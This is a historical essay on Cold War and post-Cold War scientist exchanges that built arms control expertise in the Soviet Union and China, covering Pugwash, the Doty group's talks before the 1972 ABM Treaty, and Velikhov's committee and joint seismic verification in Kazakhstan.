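# Cultivating arms control expertise in China and the Soviet Union through scientist exchanges

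## What arms control experts do and how scientists from rival states meet

Arms control means agreed limits on testing, making, deploying or using weapons, and ways to check that states keep to them. From the late 1950s, American scientists, universities and foundations looked for people in the Soviet Union, and later in China, with whom they could work out such limits. They wanted specialists who could discuss a problem in technical terms and also reach their own government. Where they did not find a community of such specialists, they sometimes helped to build one through conferences, training, laboratory visits and occasionally salaries. Most of this work concerned nuclear weapons, and physicists, including some who had designed the bombs, did much of it.

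### Why the work needs both physics and policy

Verification is the technical and legal means of finding out whether a state keeps an agreement. To verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, analysts have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, because seismometers thousands of kilometers away pick up both. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which sends strong compression waves through the body of the earth and comparatively weak waves along the surface. An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, and it usually makes larger surface waves than an explosion with equally strong body waves. Depth also helps, since nobody can dig a test shaft tens of kilometers down. Analysts can usually identify large events, but the signal from a small one is lost in background noise, and a state that wants to cheat can muffle a blast by setting it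 off in a big cavity.

A seismologist can therefore estimate how many events a given network will leave unexplained each year. The acceptable number depends on what a state could gain from one small secret test and how many foreign inspectors it would let in to look at a suspicious site. Negotiators might trade more stations for fewer inspections, for example, and they need someone who can work out what they would lose in each trade.

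In 1958 the American, Soviet and British governments tried to keep science and politics apart. Specialists met in Geneva to settle the technical questions, and diplomats were to take over from there. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) recounts that the scientists agreed on a way to police a test ban, but new test data and research soon exposed loopholes in it. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford particle physicist who led the American side in the 1959 technical talks on detecting tests in space, came to regard the separation of science from politics as "essentially a failure". Whenever the two delegations disagreed, the Soviet scientists thought verification would be easier than the Americans did, and each side's view suited its own government. By July 1960 President Eisenhower's science advisers were telling him that the United States would have to make "a purely political decision" about a ban.

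The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect. Wang reports that historians mostly credit the treaty to Kennedy and Khrushchev, who rethought the Cold War after the Cuban Missile Crisis, rather than to any technical breakthrough. Scientists played a smaller part. Panofsky believed that the ban on tests in space depended heavily on the 1959 talks, and scientific advice helped dispel what Kennedy called "vague fears" about the risks of a ban.

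### Tracks, and the forums that used them

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 meetings are between officials, Track 1.5 meetings bring together experts and officials attending in a private capacity, and Track 2 meetings include only non-officials. These labels fit American professors, who are plainly not diplomats, better than Soviet or Chinese specialists, who drew a state salary even when they were invited as private individuals. The same meeting could therefore be Track 2 for the American visitors and closer to Track 1.5 for their hosts. In *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, Pan writes that Panofsky took part in both Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks with China.

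The best-known forum is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London, signed by Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. According to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, people from twenty-five countries had taken part by 1962, and some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967. A Continuing Committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Participants came as individuals, at least in principle, and the hope was that they would quietly pass ideas on to people in government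 at home.

Eaton, the patron of the Pugwash conferences, nearly brought them to an end. He liked publicity and Khrushchev, and in 1960, an American election year, the US participants feared that attending a conference in Moscow would get them attacked at home as Communist sympathizers. They had the meeting postponed and publicly distanced themselves from Eaton. Carola Sachse's chapter in the same volume describes the rule that came out of the quarrel, that the conferences would be "private, but not secret". The Moscow conference took place that November. Two of the Americans involved in Pugwash, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, soon became advisers to President Kennedy, which made governments much more interested in the conferences. British officials had once dismissed them as Communist front gatherings. By 1962 they were backing two conferences in England and trying to influence who went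 and what the British delegates would say, which made Pugwash's claim to independence harder to defend.

The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, began an exchange program with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1959, mostly for visits by individual researchers. In 1980 it founded the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, or CISAC (Stanford University has a separate center with the same initials). According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the committee held its first closed meeting with a Soviet counterpart in January 1982 and about thirty meetings over the next two decades.

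Pugwash gathered people from dozens of countries, while the academy's committee met one foreign group at a time. Panofsky, who chaired the committee in the 1980s, explained its rules to Chinese scientists in 1988, when he was trying to open a dialogue with them. According to Wang, he promised that there would be no communiqués, joint statements or public reports, but he also told them that the committee kept American officials fully informed. Its sixteen members at the time were technically outside government, but they included a former Air Force chief of staff and a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

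### Who paid

The Chinese first asked Panofsky where his budget came from. He answered that it came from private foundations and the academy's own accumulated funds. Such funding was typical of American work in this field. Government money would have made the talks look official, and a government could cut it off when relations soured.

The Ford Foundation did the most to make arms control a university subject. In 1973 its board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security. Harvard got $3 million of it, and Cornell, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others also received grants. Ford worried that the physicists who had worked on arms control since the Second World War would retire without successors. It also supported private meetings between American and Soviet scientists. The MacArthur Foundation started a program on peace and security in 1984 and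 soon became one of the largest funders. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World*, which dismisses the whole enterprise as wishful thinking about treaties, put MacArthur's spending on global security at $27.5 million in 1997 and a Carnegie Corporation program's at $13.2 million.

Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* examines what foundation funding contributed to one well-studied case, the American program of the 1990s that helped to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought the principal author of a Harvard study of the Soviet arsenal together with Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the senators who went on to sponsor the program. This contribution was visible and fairly inexpensive. The report also describes a slower one that its sources covered less well, which is that Carnegie and MacArthur had been funding research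 in the field for over a decade. Such research matters because a meeting with senators is of little use if nobody has done the study.

Foundations also lose interest. Ford turned to domestic problems after the Cold War, and Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* describes a final $30 million in funding through 2023.

### The two host systems

In the Soviet Union, the main point of contact for foreign scientists was the Academy of Sciences, which elected the country's leading researchers as members and ran hundreds of state institutes. Two of these specialized in foreign policy: the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, founded in 1956, and the Institute of the USA, founded in 1967 and later extended to cover Canada. A separate ministry ran the laboratories that designed Soviet bombs, so Americans who came to Moscow to talk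 about arms control mostly met academicians and policy analysts, some of whom had good access to the leadership.

The Communist Party kept a close watch on who talked to foreigners. *Party, Peers, Publicity*, Fabian Lüscher's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, uses Soviet records to trace the early years. When Russell wrote to the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn in 1955 about his planned statement, the party's top body approved the cautious reply. It also approved the delegation that went to London that August to discuss the statement. The delegation's leader, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, was a vice president of the Academy and had been a party member since 1932. He reported on his trips to the Central Committee or to Khrushchev himself. Once the Soviet Pugwash group formally existed, the Academy's governing Presidium usually gave it directives.

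China's specialists had much closer ties to the weapons program. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, was at the top of the hierarchy. Below it, the Commission on Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND) oversaw weapons research in the 1980s and 1990s. The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) designs the country's nuclear weapons, and its arms control research came to be based at its theoretical institute in Beijing, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM).

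Outsiders had trouble finding the right Chinese partner. The American academy first approached its obvious counterpart, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which replied that a civilian institution was not the proper partner. Wang shows that Panofsky needed Zhu Guangya, the physicist who had organized the bomb project and by then held a senior post at COSTIND. Even Zhu had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission before the dialogue could begin. In 1991 the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control was formed as a standing counterpart to the American committee, with Zhu as chairman. It later operated under a nominally nongovernmental association, but every member was a government employee, and Zhu declined to seek foreign foundation money for Chinese arms control research.

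### Four things an exchange can be for

In 1977 a panel of the US academy listed the purposes of scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. The list, which the National Research Council reprints, includes training young scientists, promoting trade and easing political tension. Four aims matter for arms control, and organizers often pursued several at once without saying which had priority.

One purpose of the exchanges is to learn what the other side thinks and can do. This is probably the easiest purpose to check, by asking whether travelers came home with something new. The 1977 panel valued the exchanges partly because they kept Americans abreast of Soviet science. The other side learns too. A second academy panel found in 1982 that the Soviets had on occasion assigned exchange visitors to gather information outside their agreed fields of study.

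Another aim is to teach the other side skills. The 1977 panel thought that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them. Historians can count some results of teaching, such as graduates, courses and published papers. Pan notes that many diplomats in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department trained in the United States. But a well-trained negotiator may just bargain better for his own government, so counting trainees does little to show whether any government's policy changed.

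Changing the other government's policy is the most ambitious aim, and success is the hardest to prove because governments nearly always have other reasons for what they do. When a Chinese participant asked Panofsky in 1988 whether his committee's advice influenced decisions, he replied that "we can't be certain", even though he was talking about Washington, where he had advised governments for decades. The uncertainty is far greater for Beijing, where most of the relevant archives remain closed.

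Finally, an exchange can keep a channel open, which may be worth funding even in years when nobody learns much or changes their mind. After the Soviet government sent the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov into internal exile, the American academy suspended joint symposia and most new projects with the Soviet Academy from February 1980 until 1985, but it exempted the arms control talks.

These aims can conflict, because a channel between governments works best in private, while a new profession needs students and journals. Sachse similarly argues that Pugwash might have opened the eyes of the many scientists still designing weapons, but only with far more publicity than its "private, but not secret" approach allowed.

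### Communities of experts or instruments of the state

The organizers hoped to create what political scientists call an "epistemic community". Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines this as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some field who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to see adopted. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the idea to nuclear arms control. He argues that because nobody has ever fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, leaders had no experience to go by and relied on theories and abstract models, which carried weight because they looked scientific. In his account, an American community of scientists and strategists supplied these ideas, won over its own government, and then spread them abroad until Soviet negotiators worked with similar ones. Adler calls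 Pugwash a "switchboard" that made and maintained the connections.

In *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish version of their joint conclusion, Adler and Haas (1992) allow that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped to create. The theory therefore does not require experts to be powerful by themselves.

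The rival view holds that the state uses its scientists as instruments. In this view a delegate is a sanctioned expert, who takes part with state approval and is expected to stay within state positions. The staff of a US Senate subcommittee took this view in 1961, in conclusions printed in the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They wrote that Soviet delegates to Pugwash came from an Academy under party discipline and had far more political experience than the Americans, who attended only as individuals. They concluded that the conferences served a Soviet campaign to discredit American nuclear policy. The subcommittee existed to look for Communist influence, so its motives deserve some suspicion, but the Soviet records that Lüscher used confirm that the party had a role in choosing delegates.

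Pugwash met resistance on both sides. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism, and that in the early 1960s the US State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

In principle, timing can distinguish the two accounts. If experts carry ideas across borders, they should adopt a new view first and their government should follow. If they are instruments of their government, their statements should change only after official policy does. In practice, the written record is hard to interpret. Lüscher argues that Soviet scientists were loyal both to the party and to their foreign colleagues, and that their reports home used the party's vocabulary and stressed the points where Pugwash and the party already agreed. Such a report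 might come from an obedient delegate or from one who had found a safe way to present a foreign idea to the leadership.

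## Talks with Soviet scientists before the 1972 missile defense treaty

People who believe that private talks can change a rival government's policy often cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In 1964 the Soviet Union was building a missile defense system around Moscow. American scientists spent the next several years telling Soviet colleagues that such systems would make both countries less safe, and in 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty that kept missile defenses very small. This case is the basis of Adler's account of how American arms control ideas spread abroad. The sequence of events fits his account, but also several others.

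### Why limits on offense need limits on defense

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is an interceptor designed to destroy an incoming warhead. Suppose countries A and B have 100 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and each thinks that being able to land 100 warheads is enough to deter the other. B then builds a defense that can stop 50 warheads. A can now land only 50, so it builds 50 more missiles to get back to 100. Both countries have spent a lot of money without becoming any safer.

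The result is worse if A is cautious. A cannot test B's defense, so it assumes the system works well and builds up from 100 missiles to 150. If the defense actually stops only 20 warheads, 130 will get through, and B would suffer more in a war than if it had never built an interceptor. B may also respond to A's buildup by building more missiles of its own.

Defenses can also give each side a reason to shoot first in a crisis. Suppose B attacks and destroys 100 of A's 150 missiles on the ground. A fires back with its remaining 50, and B's defense stops them all, though it could not have stopped all 150.

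Suppose that A and B agree to stay at 100 missiles each. If B keeps its interceptors, A cannot add missiles to make up for the 50 warheads it would lose to them, so A will not sign unless the agreement also limits defenses. But if they ban only defenses, either side can still build more missiles. In 1964 the Americans were pressing for a ban on defenses, while the Soviets insisted on dealing with offense and defense together.

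### The Doty group

Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the main American group that met Soviet scientists outside Pugwash. The group was a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which is separate from the National Academy of Sciences, and its members called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. The American Academy's *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the committee's papers, dates the first organizing efforts to 1961 and the first Ford Foundation money to 1963, when Doty took over. Mikhail Millionshchikov, an engineer and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured Soviet cooperation.

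Soviet scientists first heard the case against missile defenses in January 1964 at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, where Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called for a ban, but the talk went badly. That June, the Doty group hosted Soviet scientists in Cambridge for an off-the-record meeting on missile defense, the spread of nuclear weapons and international tension. Contact then declined for about three years, though individuals kept traveling. Jeremy Stone, an arms control analyst who had written papers for the group, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013).

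Soviet leaders still supported missile defense in 1967. In February, Premier Alexei Kosygin said in London that a system which prevents an attack does not cause an arms race. In June, President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed him on the subject at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, without persuading him. In September, McNamara announced that the United States would build a "thin" defense of its own, meant mainly to stop Chinese missiles.

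### Moscow, December 1967

Doty took six colleagues to Moscow at the end of that year. Before they left, they met officials from the State Department and the US arms control agency. The US government had already proposed official talks and was waiting for an answer, and *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records a widely shared view that the scientists could help most by getting the Soviets to accept.

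The American party included Ruina, Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. The Soviet participants were Millionshchikov, the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Pyotr Kapitsa, Georgi Arbatov of the Institute of the USA, and six others. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* shows how closely the Soviet side was tied to the government and military. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer, was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that ran Soviet weapons programs. The observers at the back of the room included a colonel general from the General Staff, a first deputy defense minister and a KGB colonel. Officials responsible for Soviet weapons could therefore hear the Americans' argument directly instead of relying on academicians to pass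 it on.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967) is the American record of the three days of talks. The participants spent one day almost entirely on Vietnam. Doty opened by discussing the spiral of action and reaction. Ruina said Soviet defenses had made it hard for American opponents of missile defense to win the argument at home. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, said the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defenses. Wiesner favored cutting each side to 100 to 200 rockets, and thought defenses would be extremely unsettling at that level.

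The Soviet side accepted some of this. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, agreed that defenses could affect how many missiles the other side built. He did not agree that they drove improvements in quality, which he expected to continue with or without them. Shchukin still thought that improving one's defenses was perfectly moral. He also pointed out that if a thin defense was one that did not affect the balance, it was a cobweb and would not protect anybody. Kapitsa asked why Americans praised missile submarines for being hard to destroy but worried about mobile missiles on land. (Rathjens replied that one could count submarines while they were being built.)

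The Soviets noticed the biggest change in the American position. Wiesner had conceded in a discussion paper that the Soviet preference for treating offense and defense together was "the practical problem." Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, said this was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Millionshchikov recalled that the Soviets had rejected Ruina's 1964 proposal without thinking it worth analyzing. He said that after the Second World War they could not tell their public to give up defenses while offensive weapons remained. He was very satisfied that his American colleagues had changed their position.

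Millionshchikov thought it was too early to send the questions to governments. If he recommended them to a Soviet leader, he said, he would be "examined as if he were a student" and would not know the answers. But the two sides agreed on a list for further study, and the first item was whether they could find acceptable limits on missile defenses.

### What the governments signed

In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready for talks on both offensive and defensive missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. The treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972 banned nationwide missile defenses and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two countries cut the limit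 to one site each. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

Wiesner's 1967 paper listed four possible outcomes, and this package is closest to the one Khvostov preferred, which combined limits on offense with a limited defense. On that point the Americans had adopted the Soviet position, but the very low ceiling on defenses was much closer to what the Americans had been asking for.

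Blagonravov's prediction about quality proved fairly accurate. The agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Americans had described multiple warheads as a response to Soviet defenses, but they kept deploying them after the treaty limited those defenses, and the Soviets soon did the same.

### Evidence that the talks changed Soviet minds

In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case that transnational networks of scientists and physicians influenced Soviet arms control policy. He follows these networks from the Khrushchev years into the 1990s. On missile defense, he argues that American scientists persuaded influential Soviet scientists, who then persuaded the leadership. A small group around Brezhnev and Kosygin made the decision, so a few well-connected people might have been enough to sway it.

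Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, written for potential funders of such talks, reviews Evangelista's evidence. The claim that some scientists changed their minds is fairly well supported. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, presumably Millionshchikov, seems to have been deeply skeptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings that two Americans who knew him credited for the change. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defenses while a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement.

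It is harder to show that the scientists then changed the leaders' minds. Evangelista can show that they had access, because some of them, or their superiors at the Academy, knew members of the leadership and the government's arms control commission. He also points out that Soviet officials came to justify limits on defenses with the Americans' strategic reasoning. Rani finds this unconvincing, because the officials may just have been using terms that American negotiators would recognize.

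The participants' own testimony is weaker evidence than it seems. Von Hippel's 1989 article *Arms Control Physics* states that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government after the conversations of 1964. Its only reference for this is a footnote in a 1984 chapter by Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who had taken part in the briefing before the Moscow trip. The 1967 minutes do not suggest that the Soviet participants had been persuaded, although Millionshchikov had good reason to express official views in front of the General Staff and the KGB.

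Soviet scientists gave their own account in a 1983 letter to American colleagues about President Reagan's plan for a new missile defense. According to von Hippel, the letter gave American physicists much of the credit for persuading leading Soviet colleagues that defenses would not work and would do more harm than good. The letter dates this to the late 1960s, which fits the minutes better than 1964 does. But its signatories wanted Americans to oppose Reagan's program, so they had a motive to emphasize past agreement between the two sides. The physicist Richard Garwin, a member of Doty's group, discusses its Moscow meetings in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) without claiming that they changed anyone's mind. He recalls that when the Soviet hosts left the room, the Americans were assured that "no word would be missed," which they took to mean that someone was recording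 them.

### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders could also have heard the case for limits from American officials. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about a lunch on January 16, 1964, the same month as the Udaipur conference. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told Dobrynin that both countries could give up building a major missile defense system, which Foster expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Rani replies that the Soviets would have trusted scientists they knew more than American officials. This is plausible, but it only shows that the scientists may have been better messengers.

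The technology may have disappointed Soviet leaders too. If their own engineers had told them that interceptors could not stop a serious attack, they would have given up very little by signing a treaty that limited interceptors. Attacking forces could overwhelm the Moscow system or destroy it first. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes American war plans that opened with massive attacks on the Soviet defenses. Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet advisers had given up on the technology or that, as Evangelista believes, many were still optimistic about it. The scientists' strategic argument could have been decisive only if some optimism remained. Rani still calls the case "a big win" for unofficial diplomacy, though one reader objected that this is hard to reconcile with even odds.

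The timing supports a third possibility, that the Soviets feared the American system. Gromyko made his announcement three days after the US Senate voted to go ahead with the thin defense. Soviet planners had to expect that a richer country with better computers would build a better system. A treaty would stop it, and the Nixon administration was willing to trade. According to the National Security Archive, administration officials valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet missile threat.

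Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted some kind of arms control agreement. Rani doubts that this desire alone would have been enough if they had still believed in missile defense, and that seems right. But combined with doubts about the Moscow system and worries about the American one, it might well have been enough without Pugwash's help.

Soviet documents have not settled whether the talks changed the Soviet decision. Evangelista, while working on his book, said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). Rani found very little evidence of scientists appealing directly to the leaders about missile defense, but because Soviet policymaking was so secretive, this does not prove that there were no such appeals. The talks very probably changed what some Soviet scientists thought, and they gave officials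 on both sides an early look at a bargain that each might accept. There is much less evidence that they changed the Soviet decision.

The Doty group kept meeting its Soviet counterparts after the treaty. Millionshchikov's death in 1973 delayed one meeting, and the last took place in Moscow in August 1975, after which the Ford grant ran out. Garwin describes the National Academy of Sciences' committee, which Doty helped found, as the group's direct successor.

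## The Committee of Soviet Scientists and joint verification experiments, 1983–1991

In the 1960s American scientists had tried to talk their Soviet colleagues out of missile defense, but in 1983 the roles were reversed. On March 23 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." His administration then set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, to research missile defenses that would rely partly on weapons in space. Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues that year to ask whether they had changed their minds about such defenses. The Federation of American Scientists, a small lobbying group that veterans of the wartime bomb project had founded in 1945, replied that it had not. According to von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who was then its chairman, no other American group answered directly.

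### Velikhov's committee

Evgeny Velikhov ran the Soviet fusion program and was a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, posts that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had held before him. He knew a lot about high-powered lasers, and around 1980 he helped review a proposal to put missile interceptors in orbit, which the government rejected. In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, Velikhov calls that debate a "vaccination" that let Soviet scientists respond to Reagan's speech within weeks.

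On May 19, 1983, at a conference of scientists in Moscow, Velikhov organized the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. He told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists, including himself, about nuclear arms control. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, from the previous generation, had both died. Velikhov also wanted to reopen the old debate over missile defense with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would make the case against it and American scientists would take that case to Washington.

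Velikhov later gave Spencer a more practical reason in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*. Independent American groups did not want to work with the official Soviet Academy, and the federation had joined a partial boycott over the Soviet government's treatment of Andrei Sakharov. Velikhov already chaired the Academy's group that met with the US academy's committee, so his new committee gave him a second, less formal channel.

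Velikhov had three deputies. Roald Sagdeev, a plasma physicist, directed the Academy's Space Research Institute, which had about 3,000 employees. Sergei Kapitsa, the son of Pyotr Kapitsa, worked at the Institute of Physical Problems and hosted a popular television program on science. Andrei Kokoshin, an engineer turned military historian, headed the political-military division of the Institute of the USA and Canada. All of them spoke fluent English. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel says it was not a coincidence that Velikhov and Sagdeev came from fusion research. Nobody expected fusion to produce practical results soon, so governments let their fusion scientists travel and cooperate.

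### From a visit to joint research

In November 1983 the federation sent von Hippel, Jeremy Stone, the physicist John Holdren and a staff member, John Pike, to Moscow and Tbilisi. Stone's diary of the trip, in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Visit to Moscow Initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983), records that the committee had decided, after some internal debate, to produce studies and not just declarations. Stone called this "a startling new development."

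Two weeks later Velikhov took a delegation to Washington for a Senate forum on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate after a nuclear war. By January 1984 he had started four joint studies, which the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984) lists with their sponsors. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences sponsored the study on weapons in space, the federation the one on strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Pugwash the one on the technical basis for a nuclear weapons freeze, and a Princeton program the one on the smallest arsenal that would still deter an attack.

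The committee had by then finished a study of space-based defenses, led by Sagdeev and Kokoshin. It estimated that about 18 orbiting stations with 5-megawatt lasers and 4-meter mirrors could destroy only about 15 intercontinental missiles in 1,000 seconds if the attacker launched them all at once. To destroy 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds, the lasers would need 60 megawatts, 15-meter mirrors, and 700 to 800 tonnes of fuel instead of 45. If a defense had three layers and each stopped 90 percent of the missiles that reached it, one missile in a thousand would get through, so an attacker who fired 1,000 missiles with ten warheads each would still land ten warheads. The committee put the cost of a single layer at roughly $400 billion and the cost of countermeasures at 1 or 2 percent of that.

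The authors worked from basic physics and American magazines such as *Aviation Week*. Even so, when the committee published its analysis as a book, angry Soviet citizens wrote letters demanding that its members be prosecuted for revealing how the Soviet Union would defeat the American system.

The largest joint program began in February 1987, when the federation and the committee agreed on five years of research into arms reductions. About 20 Americans, nearly all of them physicists, worked on it with six physicists from Sagdeev's institute and four analysts from Kokoshin's. They studied how to check the dismantling of warheads without revealing their design, how to count nuclear cruise missiles at sea, and how to verify bans on reactors in orbit and on tests of anti-satellite lasers. In March, the federation told its members it would need much more money. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, the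 Carnegie Corporation and an anonymous donor paid for the American side.

### Access to Gorbachev

In 1983, the Americans did not know whether their hosts had any influence. They learned later that Velikhov was advising Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) say in *An appreciation* that the two men had been friends since their student days. Velikhov could take ideas straight to Gorbachev and also arranged for him to hear them from foreigners.

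In July 1986, for example, he had von Hippel brief Gorbachev on how to detect secret nuclear tests. Opponents of a test ban had argued that the Soviets could wait for an earthquake and set off a bomb while the ground was shaking. Von Hippel showed a 1979 recording, made in Norway, of an earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. The earthquake hid everything else at frequencies of about 1 to 3 cycles per second, but it was much weaker between about 3 and 5, where the record clearly showed a 500-ton explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometers away. *Pravda* put the meeting on its front page the next day. In a 2013 account, von Hippel says he knew that Soviet reformers were using him to show foreign support for their proposals. He suspects that they liked his title, which made him sound like the chairman of all American scientists.

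Kokoshin used foreigners in a similar way. He favored "nonoffensive defense," the idea that armies should give up tanks and other weapons suited to invasion, and he urged von Hippel and three West European analysts to write to Gorbachev about it, which they did in October 1987. Gorbachev replied a month later that their proposal was close to his own thinking, and in December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The letter may have helped, but Kokoshin and a senior Foreign Ministry official already held this view, and Gorbachev said that he did too.

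Velikhov's committee also gets some of the credit for the Soviet decision not to copy Star Wars. Its report had recommended an "asymmetric response" of cheap countermeasures, and Gorbachev adopted this policy. Over about two years the government phased out most of its own missile defense programs of this kind. But Velikhov also advised the government officially. At the end of 1983 the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked him to chair a group that wrote a classified report on the same subject, and the review of around 1980 had already rejected a Soviet version of the system. Richard Garwin taught the Soviet scientists a good deal about the weaknesses of particular American designs, but they probably would have reached their conclusion without him.

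They were less successful at persuading the leadership to ignore the American program. Until 1987 the Soviet government refused to make deep cuts in its missiles unless the United States limited missile defense. Velikhov told Spencer that the ministries and the Central Committee believed the Americans would build the system whatever happened, and that he "was not strong enough to counteract it." Gorbachev dropped the condition after an adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, urged him to and Sakharov, newly back from exile, publicly argued for dropping it.

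The moratorium on anti-satellite tests, which Yuri Andropov announced in August 1983, owed more to the official academies than to the new committee. Garwin and Velikhov had discussed a ban on space weapons when the academies' committees met in Washington that March, a week before Reagan's speech. Velikhov then took the idea to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff. Much of the draft treaty that the Soviet Union submitted to the United Nations came from a model that Garwin and another American physicist had written, which is stronger evidence of influence than recollections of conversations. The moratorium also suited the Soviets, since they had already tested an interceptor while the Americans were still developing a new one. The Reagan administration rejected the treaty, but from 1985 Congress withheld money for tests against targets in space.

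### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and some officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov, who had already discussed the idea with Gorbachev, asked von Hippel whether a private group might want to come and check.

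Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, already had a plan for seismic stations in both countries, but the Soviet Foreign Ministry had rejected it. Stone suggested trying the Academy instead, and Sagdeev's delegation liked the idea. In May 1986 three Western groups came to a workshop in Moscow. A group of parliamentarians could take part only if the United States joined the moratorium, and a seismologist from the US Geological Survey needed permission from his own government. Cochran had brought the chairman of the NRDC's board, who could commit the organization on the spot. The NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations.

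The agreement called for three stations around the main test site in each country. Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, recruited the American team, which worked with the Soviet Academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth. In July 1986 the team set up portable seismometers on a granite outcrop near the Semipalatinsk test site, and later installed permanent ones in boreholes 100 meters deep. Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that the first station was 100 kilometers from the test site, but *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) gives the distance as about 200 kilometers. The first recordings showed earthquakes but no tests.

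To test the equipment's sensitivity, the scientists recorded chemical explosions of ten tons, or a hundredth of a kiloton. They could reliably detect one from 650 kilometers away in the Soviet Union but only from 300 kilometers away in the United States. Velikhov explained that Semipalatinsk sits on hard rock, while Nevada is more like "the children's sandbox," so seismic waves fade faster there. American officials had accused the Soviets of exceeding the agreed limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests, but analysts would overestimate the size of Soviet explosions if they assumed that seismic waves faded as quickly at Semipalatinsk as in Nevada.

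Three stations near one test site could not police the whole country. They did give seismologists data for designing a network that might.

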